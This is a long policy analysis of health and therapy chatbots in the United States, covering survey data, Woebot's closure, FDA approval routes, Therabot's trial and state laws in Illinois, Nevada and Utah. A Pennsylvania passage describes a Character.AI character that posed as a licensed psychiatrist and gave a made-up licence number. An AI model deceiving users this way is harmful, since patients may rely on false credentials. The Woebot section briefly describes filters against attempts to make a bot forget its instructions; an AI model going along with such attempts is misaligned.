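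In the Rock Health survey, 40% of AI users consulted a doctor, nurse or other professional after using a chatbot, 42% looked for more information elsewhere, and 18% adjusted their medication. Changing a dose is one of the riskier things a patient can do on a chatbot's advice. Rock Health did not report how many of those who adjusted their medication spoke to a professional first.

This overlap complicates the harm formula in the first section, in which each former user of a blocked tool switches to only one alternative. Many patients use both a chatbot and a doctor for the same problem. A doctor who sees the patient in time can correct bad advice, so the chatbot's harm rate should be lower among patients who also see a doctor, although some never tell the doctor that they asked a chatbot. The formula would need separate harm rates for people who use only the chatbot and people who use both.

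### Testing for displacement

People were curious or embarrassed about their health, had questions late at night, and looked up symptoms online before there were medical chatbots to approve. Karandeep Singh, who oversees health AI at the University of California San Diego's health system, described AI tools to the Associated Press as "a better entry portal into web search". If he is right, much of the new use continues an old habit and would have happened under any rules for medical AI.

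The kinds of people who ask chatbots about health also fit this explanation. Kikuchi and colleagues found that adults under 50, graduates, people with higher incomes and Asian Americans were more likely to do so, and that the same groups were more likely to use chatbots for any purpose. Rock Health found that AI users used every type of medical care it asked about more than other people did, although their health and rates of chronic illness were similar. Seeing doctors may increase chatbot use, because patients leave with diagnoses, prescriptions and lab results to look up.

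The growth is also too large for the state restrictions to explain much of it. Illinois, which banned AI therapy in August 2025, has less than 4% of the American population. Even if every adult there had started asking chatbots about health because of the ban, the national share would have risen by less than 4 points, but KFF's monthly figure rose by 12. Use has also grown among people who seldom struggle to get care. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports that the biggest increases were among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older.

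The reasons people give can't settle whether they use general chatbots because no approved one is available, since an approved chatbot could also be quick and private. If the FDA had cleared a good one in 2024, some people who wanted an immediate answer might have used it instead of ChatGPT, even though none of them would now give its absence as a reason. The reasons do count against the simpler claim that large numbers of patients lost an approved chatbot and moved to a general one. Few patients had an approved chatbot to lose, because the FDA had not authorised any device using generative AI.

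A shortage of care better explains why some patients cite cost or access as a reason for using chatbots. A patient who cannot pay for a visit lacks a doctor, whatever the FDA does about chatbots. In May, KFF asked people why they used social media for health information, and 17% said a major reason was having no regular professional or being unable to afford one. A similar share of AI users gave these reasons, even though regulators aren't blocking an approved alternative to social media. The comparison is rougher than KFF suggests, because the social media question combined two problems that the AI question separated. The share of AI users who cited at least one of them could be anywhere from 19%, if the two groups overlapped completely, to 37%, if they didn't overlap at all.

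The same people are still the most likely to benefit from an approved tool. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to ask AI about mental health (30% against 14%), but equally likely to ask about physical health. A low-cost, well-tested therapy app might suit some of them, and a rule that delayed it would leave them with ChatGPT. Between 19% and 37% of KFF's users is about 6% to 12% of all adults. The number of displaced users in that group depends on how many would choose an approved tool over a free general chatbot, especially if the approved one charged a fee or required a prescription.

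None of the surveys included a question about whether a restriction had blocked a tool that people wanted. This was not among KFF's reasons, Pew's eight purposes or Gallup's twelve reasons. Gallup did let people write in another reason, and in West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)* 8% of recent users did. Even if all of them meant a blocked app, displacement that people were aware of would account for at most a small minority of use. But people who have never heard of an app that failed to launch wouldn't give its absence as a reason, so write-in answers would miss this kind of displacement almost entirely.

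In West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, respondents could already choose symptom checkers such as Ada and Buoy, or mental health chatbots such as Wysa and Replika, alongside ChatGPT. It would help if Gallup also asked them whether any of these tools had become unavailable to them in the past year, and what they used instead. A national sample would still be too small to measure the effect of one state's law. About 210 of Gallup's 5,660 respondents would live in Illinois, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points on a share near 30%, too wide to detect a 4-point shift like the one in the first section's example.

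### Chatbots from hospitals and insurers

In Rock Health's survey, 23% of all respondents had used ChatGPT for health information, while 5% had used a chatbot from a hospital or other provider and 4% one from their insurer. One could conclude from this that patients prefer general chatbots, and that introducing approved tools would change little.

But the survey measured use, and Rock Health did not report how many respondents had access to a provider's or insurer's chatbot. If only a fifth did, the 5% who used a provider's chatbot would be a quarter of those who could have, slightly more than the share of all respondents who used ChatGPT. If nearly everyone had access, 5% would mean that patients had clearly rejected these chatbots. Some of them may also only book appointments or answer billing questions, which would make them poor substitutes for a general chatbot that will discuss chest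 pain.

Rock Health has a commercial interest in the conclusion that consumers are adopting AI faster than the health system. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* describes it as a digital health venture fund, and Rock Health's own article ends by inviting readers to contact its advisory business and investment team. Companies that believe patients are already turning to AI have more reason to buy its advice or seek its investment. Its total of 32% is close to KFF's and Pew's, so this interest probably matters more for how it interprets the numbers than for the numbers themselves. Rock Health also surveyed people only online and in English, which leaves out many of those with the least access to care.

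Patients' habit of using general chatbots would be hard to break even if a good approved one were available. Half of American adults already use a general chatbot, and about two-thirds of those use it for health. They can ask it a health question without a new account, password or referral. Some would switch if a doctor recommended something better, but a patient who already has ChatGPT open to plan dinner will often ask it about a headache too.

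## Woebot's closure and the cost of federal approval

Woebot was a phone app that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches them to notice and question the thoughts that make them feel worse. It was the closest thing Americans had to an approved chatbot, although no regulator had ever cleared it. It launched in 2017 and closed on 30 June 2025. Its founder, the clinical psychologist Alison Darcy, blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation.

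### How Woebot worked

Woebot looked like a chat window, but its maker, Woebot Health, wrote all of its lines in advance. Users could type in only a few places and usually picked a reply from a list, according to STAT health technology reporter Aguilar (2023). A scripted program can't invent a drug dose or talk a user further into a delusion, though it can misinterpret a message and send the wrong line.

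In a 2017 trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile compared students who used Woebot for two weeks with students who received only information. Depression symptoms fell significantly more in the Woebot group, according to *Woebot Alternative*, a page that markets a rival app. Two weeks is a short time in the course of a depression, and Darcy was testing her own product. In 2021 the FDA gave Woebot's programme for postpartum depression a Breakthrough Device designation, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*. The designation gives a maker closer contact with the agency's reviewers but does not authorise the product. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* lists versions for adults, adolescents and mothers, none of which the FDA had evaluated.

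After ChatGPT appeared, Woebot Health tested whether a language model could write some of its chatbot's lines. In October 2023 it randomly assigned 160 American adults to use either a generative version (81 people) or the scripted one (79) for two weeks. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues) describes several layers of checks between the user and the model. One classifier looked for signs that a person intended to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the app withheld the message from the model and offered a list of helplines. Another classifier caught off-topic messages, including attempts to make the bot forget its instructions. The prompt told the model not to diagnose or give medical advice, and the software checked each reply for banned words before sending it.

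Users of the generative and scripted versions were about equally satisfied. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, against 69% for the scripted one. Staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found no diagnosis, medical advice or offensive language. They flagged a reply to someone who had written only that they were hungover, in which the bot said this could mean "having a good time and creating memories".

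The trial found no failures in 2,207 replies, but if failures are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 740. Each person received about 27 generated replies, so up to one user in 27 could get a bad one in a fortnight. The trial excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or a recent suicide attempt, and its outcomes did not include symptoms of depression or anxiety. It shows that a company could keep an early language model within narrow limits, at least for a small group who were not in crisis.

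### Darcy's account

In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), published a few days after the app closed, Darcy said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it. The accompanying newsletter, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), gives more of her reasoning. The cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements had been a problem even before the company turned to generative AI. Language models added another, because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on them. Darcy kept the company going with nine people, who were working on something that would avoid the FDA.

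The FDA did not order the app to close, and Woebot had run for eight years without authorisation. A company needs authorisation to sell software as a treatment, so the requirements Darcy described were an obstacle to Woebot entering that new business.

### The FDA's two routes

The easier route is to sell a wellness product, as the maker of Replika does. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised in January, an app may claim that tracking sleep and exercise can help people live well with anxiety, but not that it treats the condition. The product must also be low risk. The FDA judges this by asking whether it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses an intervention or technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. These questions suit physical devices better than chatbots. A chatbot clearly passes the first two, but the third depends on whether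 the FDA thinks the risk of bad advice to a suicidal user calls for such controls.

The January revision mostly helped makers of wearable sensors. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law firm's commentary, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that neither the revision nor the clinical software guidance issued the same day specifically mentions AI, although Marty Makary, then the commissioner, presented both as deregulation of AI. One new passage in the revision denies wellness status to products whose functions include references to specific diseases or treatment guidance. Read literally, it would exclude any chatbot that discusses bipolar disorder on request. But the passage follows a set of rules about sensors, and elsewhere the same document allows claims that name diabetes and migraine.

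Makary told Fox Business that "we're not going to outrun that lion", referring to products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, as quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. He had left the agency by July 2026, when Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* that his successor had disowned some of his other policy statements.

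Therapy software can get FDA clearance as a medical device, but the requirements are demanding. For existing therapy software that does not use AI, the FDA requires software validation, a hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials, according to the minutes of its November 2025 advisory meeting. The FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, on 30 July 2026, according to a tracker on the website of the app Veisund (Moen, 2026, *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*).

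The advisers at the November meeting wanted more than this from generative products. For the hypothetical prescription therapist, they asked for a stronger comparison than a waiting list, measures of both how patients feel and how well they function, and a count of the crises the software missed. Testing would begin under a clinician's supervision. They considered a non-prescription version much riskier. The riskiest, in their view, was a version that would diagnose and treat several kinds of sadness in people who had never seen a clinician. That version is the closest to how many people already use ChatGPT, which the chair had excluded from the discussion.

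The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes a possible approach loosely modelled on the training of doctors. A product would first pass benchmark tests and then show in clinical use that it performs as intended. Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments before the deadline of 19 October. The agency had not yet developed its policy when *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on the comments on 3 November.

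No generative therapy chatbot appears to have received authorisation in the meantime. Moen counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in late September, and none was a generative product for a mental health condition. Moen's tracker has a commercial publisher and omits the August discussion paper, but its count agrees with what the FDA told its advisers ten months earlier. Moen's *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026) reports that by 25 October the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot to diagnose a mental disorder, although its list includes six AI aids for diagnosing autism.

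In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app in which a language model talks patients through changes to their insulin, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. This is hard to reconcile with MedTech Dive's report that the agency had authorised no device using generative AI, unless UpDoc counts as a dose calculator with a chat interface. The FDA put it in the same category as dose calculators, and a fixed algorithm, not the language model, sets the dose.

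The other is a pilot that lets four companies offer their products to patients without standard authorisation if they send the FDA data on how the products perform. Two of the four, Limbic and SonderMind, work in mental health. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) is a second-hand account of the pilot and does not specify what either company will offer. The pilot would shorten the delay that Darcy complained of, but it would mean learning about harms from patients' use of the products.

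### Therabot and the evidence so far

Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot that Nicholas Jacobson presented to the FDA's advisers, comes closest to providing the evidence they wanted. Jacobson's team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or ineffective. They then built a training set of conversations that experts wrote based on CBT principles.

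Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot in a randomised trial in 2025. Adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder, received either the chatbot or a place on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more among the Therabot users (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*). The difference was meaningful after eight weeks, and users rated the chatbot about as highly as a therapist (Associated Press, *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*).

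A waiting list is a weak comparison. People on one know they are getting no treatment, and may put off looking for other help because treatment is coming. The FDA's advisers thought such controls "may not be ideal" for studies of this kind. For shadow use, the trial also lacks the most useful comparison, a group using ChatGPT. It shows that Therabot is better than waiting, which suggests what patients might lose without it if they would otherwise do nothing. It doesn't show how much they might lose if they would otherwise talk to ChatGPT.

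Staff also monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when a reply was harmful or strayed from accepted practice. The trial tested a chatbot backed by a clinical team, which would be expensive to provide for everyone. If 100,000 users each exchanged ten messages a day with the bot and one reviewer could check 2,000 a day, the service would need 500 reviewers every day. With fewer reviewers, the rate of harm could be higher than in the trial.

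Jacobson told the Associated Press that larger studies must show whether Therabot works for large numbers of people. In Geisel School of Medicine's *Regulators Struggle to Keep Up with the Fast-Moving and Complicated Landscape*, a notice about the same article, he urges the field to proceed with "much greater caution". But he warned the FDA's advisers against allowing such tools only on prescription, because so many people already use unregulated models. In August 2026 he was still trying to establish whether a chatbot can be a responsible therapist, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

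### Whether health chatbots are already devices

The cost of approval would matter less for shadow use if general chatbots had to bear it too. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published in May 2026, Martin and Peile argue that ChatGPT Health is already a device, because one diagnostic function is enough to bring a product with many functions under the FDA's authority. If they are right, the FDA could require approval without any new law. OpenAI knew that people brought health questions to ChatGPT when it launched a health service that draws on users' own medical records. If that service has no guardrails against use for diagnosis, Martin and Peile regard the omission as part of the design and therefore as evidence of intent, despite a disclaimer that the service is not for diagnosis or treatment.

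It is doubtful that omitting a guardrail shows intent. The omission shows that OpenAI tolerates diagnosis, and a court could well decide that tolerating a use is different from intending it. Inferring intent this way would also make a search engine a medical device, since people ask it about rashes too. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for ordinary ChatGPT, because a product with "health" in its name that reads lab results invites medical questions. But if the FDA regulated only ChatGPT Health, users could paste the same lab results into ordinary ChatGPT.

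*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason* in December 2025, argues against regulation. It defends apps such as Ash and Wysa, which offer coping skills and CBT-style exercises without claiming to treat any condition. Apps that claim to treat a condition, such as Rejoyn and DaylightRx, are already medical devices, and the article warns that regulating the others the same way would make helpful products more expensive and harder to get.

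This distinction works for labels, but the article's own evidence doesn't fit it. To show that wellness chatbots help people, Reason cites a 51% fall in depressive symptoms among Therabot's users. Therabot's trial, however, recruited people with clinically significant depression and aimed to treat them. The figure also doesn't account for any improvement among people on the waiting list. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's advisers that the two categories overlap because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

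Both articles could be right about the products they discuss. ChatGPT Health may already be a medical device, while an app for breathing exercises is not. An app like Ash is harder to classify because it makes only wellness claims but holds open-ended conversations with people whose state of mind it can't verify.

### Regulation, free chatbots and money

Darcy knows more than any outsider about why Woebot closed, but as the founder of a company that raised $123 million, she also has a reason to blame a regulator rather than weak demand. She is probably right that the FDA was expensive, because her company designed its next product to avoid the agency. Trials, documentation and delay cost far more than the fees. Reason gives the annual registration fee as $11,423, less than 0.01 percent of what Woebot Health had raised.

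Regulation alone can't explain Woebot's closure, because Woebot could have stayed a wellness product, as Ash and Wysa did. But insurers would then have been unlikely to pay for it. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the FDA's advisers that insurers favour cleared prescription products and do not yet cover standalone conversational ones. Woebot's main app was free, and authorisation was its most likely way to earn money from insurers, so an expensive and uncertain approval process was also a revenue problem.

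Insurers also worry that people soon stop using most digital tools, according to Karlin. Refractor reports more than two million Woebot conversations, and *Woebot Alternative* puts the app's users at about 1.5 million, or little more than one conversation each. The conversation count may be years older than the user count, but if it is even roughly right, most people tried the app and left.

Free general chatbots made it harder for Woebot to compete. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cites a June 2025 study in which 24% of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health purposes. In Woebot's own trial, held less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, 80% of participants already used AI of some kind. Woebot's scripted software misinterpreted people about three times in ten. Replacing the scripts with a language model would have made Woebot more competitive, but the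 FDA had not said how to validate one for treatment, while OpenAI could improve ChatGPT without the agency's approval.

Monthly usage figures would help separate these explanations, but none of the accounts of the closure includes them. A steady fall from early 2023 would suggest competition from ChatGPT, while stable use until the end would suggest costs. Most likely, the FDA's requirements blocked Woebot's best chance of being paid, and free chatbots made it harder to wait.

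Yara AI, a much smaller company, closed in November 2025 for what its founder called safety reasons. Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, had built a generative therapy chatbot with the clinical psychologist Richard Stott. It had filters, supervising software and, after Illinois banned AI therapy that August, a separate mode to direct people in trouble towards human help. Braidwood told Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, that nothing alarming had happened on it. But he had come to believe that AI was dangerous for anyone in crisis, and that no clear line separated those users from people with everyday stress. OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT finally convinced him to close Yara.

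Yara was also short of money. It had less than $1 million in funding and at most a few thousand users, and it ran out of cash in July. The Illinois law made it harder to attract investors, and many potential users already relied on ChatGPT. Both companies faced legal uncertainty and a free competitor, so each founder's explanation leaves out much of what the two had in common. The founders disagreed about the technology. Darcy found it too expensive to prove that her product worked, while Braidwood doubted that a small company could make such a product safe at all.

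Braidwood's decision did not help the million people a week whose messages had alarmed him, because they were using ChatGPT. He seems to have recognised this, because when Yara closed he published its mode-switching software and templates for putting stricter limits on the leading general chatbots, since people were using them for therapy anyway and "deserve better than what they're getting from generic chatbots".

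### Where Woebot's users went

Nobody appears to have measured where Woebot's users went. Some probably moved to other specialised apps, since rivals were trying to attract them. *Woebot Alternative* recommends Wysa for CBT exercises and its publisher's own product, Lainie, for relationship advice. Others may have used ChatGPT, seen a therapist or not replaced Woebot.

By a rough calculation, Woebot's closure could have led at most 114,000 people to start using general chatbots for mental health. This assumes, for illustration, that a tenth of the 1.5 million people who had ever used Woebot, or 150,000, were still active in June 2025. If 24% of them already used language models for mental health, the rate among American adults, then 36,000 were using both before the app closed. Reaching the maximum would require all of the remaining 114,000 to choose a general chatbot. The real number is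 probably much lower, because people who discuss their moods with one app are more likely than average to have tried another, and because Woebot had users in 120 countries, many with less access to ChatGPT than Americans have.

Even an exact count would not show whether these people ended up less safe. Woebot's scripts limited what could go wrong, but its published trials were too short and too small to give a harm rate, and there is no comparable rate for ChatGPT among similar people.

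The company emailed users about the closure, let them download their conversations, and planned to anonymise account data after 31 July, according to *The Woebot Obituary*, a blog post. Before then, it could have asked users what they were using instead and compared their answers with how often they had used Woebot. That comparison would no longer be possible once the accounts were anonymous.

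## Therapy chatbots under state law in Illinois, Nevada and Utah

State laws removed therapy apps in some states and left them available in nearby ones, which in principle makes the effect of losing access much easier to measure than after Woebot's closure, which affected all its users at once. Nevada's ban on AI therapy took effect on 1 July 2025, the day after Woebot closed, and Illinois's followed at the start of August. In May, Utah had instead allowed therapy chatbots to operate under disclosure and privacy rules.

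### What the Illinois Act forbids

Under the Illinois Act, no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy through internet-based AI. The Act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" makes this definition very wide, and it could cover an app that calms students before an exam. The Act exempts self-help materials, religious counselling and peer support, meaning encouragement from people who have been through similar troubles.

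The Act also binds therapists, including psychologists, social workers, counsellors and music therapists. They may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills, prepare notes and find referrals, but they need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans without their review. They also may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, which include offering reassurance or empathy. An Illinois psychologist therefore can't give a client a therapy chatbot to use between sessions, even if she has tested it and reads every transcript, but the client can still use ChatGPT without telling her.

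The Act's list of licensed professionals omits physicians, and therefore psychiatrists. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, points out that a psychologist and a psychiatrist could treat the same patient with the same AI tool and face different liability. Read literally, the Act would also bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which legislators almost certainly did not intend. Aldhalimi also notes that the Act has no exception for FDA-authorised tools, so a company with a successful clinical trial and federal clearance would face the same ban as one with neither.

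Illinois's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each. Users face no penalty. Gerke told the Institute of Government and Public Affairs that the fine may be too small to deter companies, compared with European penalties. A company's total fine depends on what counts as one violation, which the Act does not define. If each conversation counted as a violation, a company could be fined up to $10 million for 1,000 conversations.

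Whether the Act covers ChatGPT is less clear than most accounts suggest. Because the Act forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it, a state lawyer could argue that a general chatbot breaks the law when it guides a depressed user through a CBT exercise. OpenAI could invoke the exception for "materials" and "resources" that do not purport to offer therapy, but a conversation may be neither. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* describes the Act as a ban on using tools like ChatGPT to provide therapy. Gerke reads it more narrowly, as stopping companies from marketing AI as a therapist. That reading fits better with the fact that general chatbots have stayed available in Illinois.

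### Nevada and the states that followed

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has separate rules for claims and products. A company may not state or imply that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or call it a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. This rule also covers such claims in the AI's own output, if the company knowingly programmed it to make them. A company also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. Ordinary ChatGPT is outside this product ban because OpenAI built it for general use, but the rule on claims still applies to OpenAI.

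Nevada's therapists, including psychiatrists, may use AI only for administrative work. A breach is unprofessional conduct, for which their licensing boards can discipline them. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Companies face fines of up to $15,000 per violation.

The law also requires the state's health division to publish advice on how to find licensed care, where to get free or cheap help in a crisis, and how to use AI sensibly when seeking relief from a mental health condition. This requirement is the only part of either ban meant for people who will ask a general chatbot anyway.

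| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | August 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Therapy chatbot offered to the public | Banned | Banned | Allowed, with duties |
| General chatbot | Unclear from the text | Outside the product ban, but subject to the rule on claims | Covered if a reasonable person would expect it to help with a mental health condition |
| Highest fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |

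Quartz (2026) found in a July guide that six states had acted against AI therapy in four different ways, and that only Illinois and Nevada had banned it outright. New York allows companion chatbots, but a law in force since November 2025 requires them to detect users at risk of self-harm, direct them to help, and remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day. A separate New York bill, still pending when Aldhalimi compared the laws, would follow Illinois's model, with fines of up to $50,000. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, which licenses therapists in the state, has set out a draft act alongside a summary of other states' laws.

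Other states regulate only what chatbots claim to be. Tennessee forbids AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental health professionals. California bars them from using letters such as MD or RN after a name, and Oregon reserves the title of nurse for humans, according to Athni (2026) in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*. A presidential order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers excessive, and Aldhalimi expects this to make states more reluctant to regulate AI in mental health.

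### Apps that left and apps that stayed

The clearest withdrawal was by Ash, an app marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy" while displaying a disclaimer that it did not replace a therapist. *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (Axios, 2025) reported that within days of the Illinois law, people there who tried to set up a profile received a notice that the state was still working out its policies and that Ash had "decided not to operate in Illinois". By October, the company was using the notice to urge people to email their legislators, complaining that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm", according to *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025).

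Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois but changed how it described the chatbot. The company had at first avoided calling the panda a therapist, then adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches. In late September 2025 it dropped the medical terms again, and its website changed "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that much about the Illinois law was still "very muddy".

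The two responses have opposite effects on shadow use. An Illinois resident turned away by Ash needs another source of help, and a general chatbot is the nearest one. Earkick users have nothing to replace because they can still use its panda chatbot, which the company now describes more modestly. The ban never covered meditation apps such as Calm. Any estimate of displacement in Illinois must therefore count only users of the apps that left, but the companies have not published how many people in the state used them. Early reports describe Ash refusing new profiles. If existing users kept theirs for a while, the people displaced at first were mostly prospective users.

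### The argument over the bans

A person who believes a chatbot is a therapist has a reason to stop looking for a human one. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI in therapy, told the Daily Herald that the marketing was obviously deceptive, and that people should not be able to find a "licensed" therapy bot in ChatGPT's own store. If a ban corrects that belief, more people may see a professional, which would raise p in the harm formula. The ban could then improve safety even if some users moved to ChatGPT. This is the best argument for the bans, and a study could test it.

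A therapist who gives dangerous advice can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* quotes Bob Morgan, the Illinois legislator who sponsored the Act, objecting to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability". His objection is reasonable, but it applies at least as well to general chatbots, which remained available. The Act also protects the confidentiality of conversations between clients and licensed professionals. Someone who takes the same troubles to ChatGPT because Ash is no longer available doesn't get that protection.

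Linda Michaels, a Chicago psychologist, told MindSite News that rules were needed so that "people needing therapy actually get therapy". The Act does nothing to increase the supply of therapy. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for both bans through his affiliation with the National Association of Social Workers, told Shastri that offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts because of a shortage of therapists was "such a privileged position". He is right that a shortage doesn't make a chatbot adequate, but when waiting lists are full, people turned away because of the ban are left with a general chatbot or nothing.

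Both campaigns also involved professional interests. The association's Nevada chapter (NASW-NV) led the effort there, and its *AI regulation in Nevada* describes the law as protecting the "integrity of licensed professionals" as well as the public. One stated purpose of the Illinois Act was to protect behavioural health workers' jobs, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes this as evidence that the ban isn't purely about safety. That is fair, but a self-interested rule can still protect people, and the history of midwife licensing suggests judging such a rule by what happens to patients.

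Ash's maker complains that the law removed apps like Ash and left the chatbots that cause the harm. The complaint is self-serving but has some merit, because a single-purpose app is easier to test than a general chatbot and its maker has accepted responsibility for that purpose. But no state was supervising these apps, and nobody has shown that the ones Illinois lost were safer than ChatGPT. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that chatbots rooted in science, built with experts and monitored by humans could help people before they reach a crisis, but added, "That's not what's on the commercial market currently." Earkick's panda has a panic button that contacts a trusted person, but its maker never intended the app for preventing suicide.

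The more serious problem is that the bans give a good app no way to win approval. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team ran the Therabot trial, objected that Illinois offered developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly objects that the state may deny its residents a safe and effective treatment. Few tested products existed in 2025, so a ban did little harm. The harm grows as better products appear, and an Illinois company that wanted to build one would have to test it on the public in another state.

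### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

In May 2026 Pennsylvania took a narrower approach, bringing an action against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over characters that posed as licensed health professionals. According to the complaint, one called "Emilie" claimed to be a psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London and licensed in Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom. It gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and presented itself as able to assess whether medication could help a depressed patient. Athni reports that Governor Josh Shapiro called the action the first enforcement of its kind by an American governor.

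The state relied on its existing Medical Practice Act, which counts falsely presenting oneself as licensed as unauthorised practice. The Act also lets the state seek a court order against unlawful practice without first showing that a patient was harmed. Users create the characters, but the state acted only against the company. It is therefore asking a court to decide whether a platform is responsible under medical licensing law for what a user-created character claims about itself.

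This approach avoids the main problem of the Illinois ban. If Pennsylvania wins, Emilie can no longer claim to be a psychiatrist, but users keep their chatbots and so have no reason to move to less supervised ones. The approach also covers a service sold for entertainment, which a law aimed at therapy products can miss. But the platform has more than 18 million characters, and checking their names and descriptions would miss a character that invents credentials when a user asks, so the company would need software that detects such claims in conversation.

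A rule against false claims does not regulate the advice a chatbot gives. A character that admits to being fictional can still discourage someone from taking an antidepressant, and so can ChatGPT. The rule protects people more when they rely on the claimed credentials. Someone who thinks a psychiatrist has assessed them may skip the real appointment, and may be more careful if they know the character is fictional. But some teenagers grieved for companions they knew were artificial, so disclosure may do less than its supporters hope.

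### Utah's rules for therapy chatbots

Utah's law covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold the kind of conversation a person would have in confidence with a therapist. It applies only if the maker has represented the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health*, 2025). The law probably does not cover scripted programs such as the original Woebot, but it might well cover ChatGPT, because many reasonable people believe ChatGPT can help them manage anxiety. Utah's definition could therefore be broader than Nevada's ban on products, although Utah's duties are much lighter.

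A covered chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before first use, again after a gap of seven days, and whenever a user asks. Its maker may not sell users' messages or health information, and may share them only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that helps run the service. The maker also may not use what people type to choose which products to advertise to them.

Utah's law leaves the quality of the therapy largely to the chatbot's maker. The public radio station KUER (2025) describes best practices under which a chatbot should pose no greater risk than a human therapist and its maker should involve therapists in development. These practices are optional, but a maker that writes and follows a suitable policy and files it with the state gains a defence if the state accuses it of a violation, according to the National Law Review. Aldhalimi objects that this makes the clinical safety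 measures voluntary, and that the law never defines how much involvement by therapists is enough. A maker could therefore satisfy the law with very little involvement.

Utah also supervises individual products more closely. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company in return for safeguards and regular reports. In December 2024 it signed one such agreement with ElizaChat, an app meant to support teenagers' mental wellness at school. The app must alert trusted adults in severe cases, and the company has 30 days to correct conversations that stray into therapy requiring a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. Parents must consent. The office's page, *ElizaChat*, describes a phased introduction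 in participating school districts but gives no results.

### The prescription pilots

In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic, an AI company, renew prescriptions through a chatbot. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs, including some psychiatric ones, but no controlled substances. The AI may not prescribe new drugs or change a treatment plan. It must verify the medication, check for side effects, allergies and interactions with other drugs, and pass complicated cases to a physician. The agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), also requires the chatbot to tell users, before discussing a renewal, who runs it, that it is AI, how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state.

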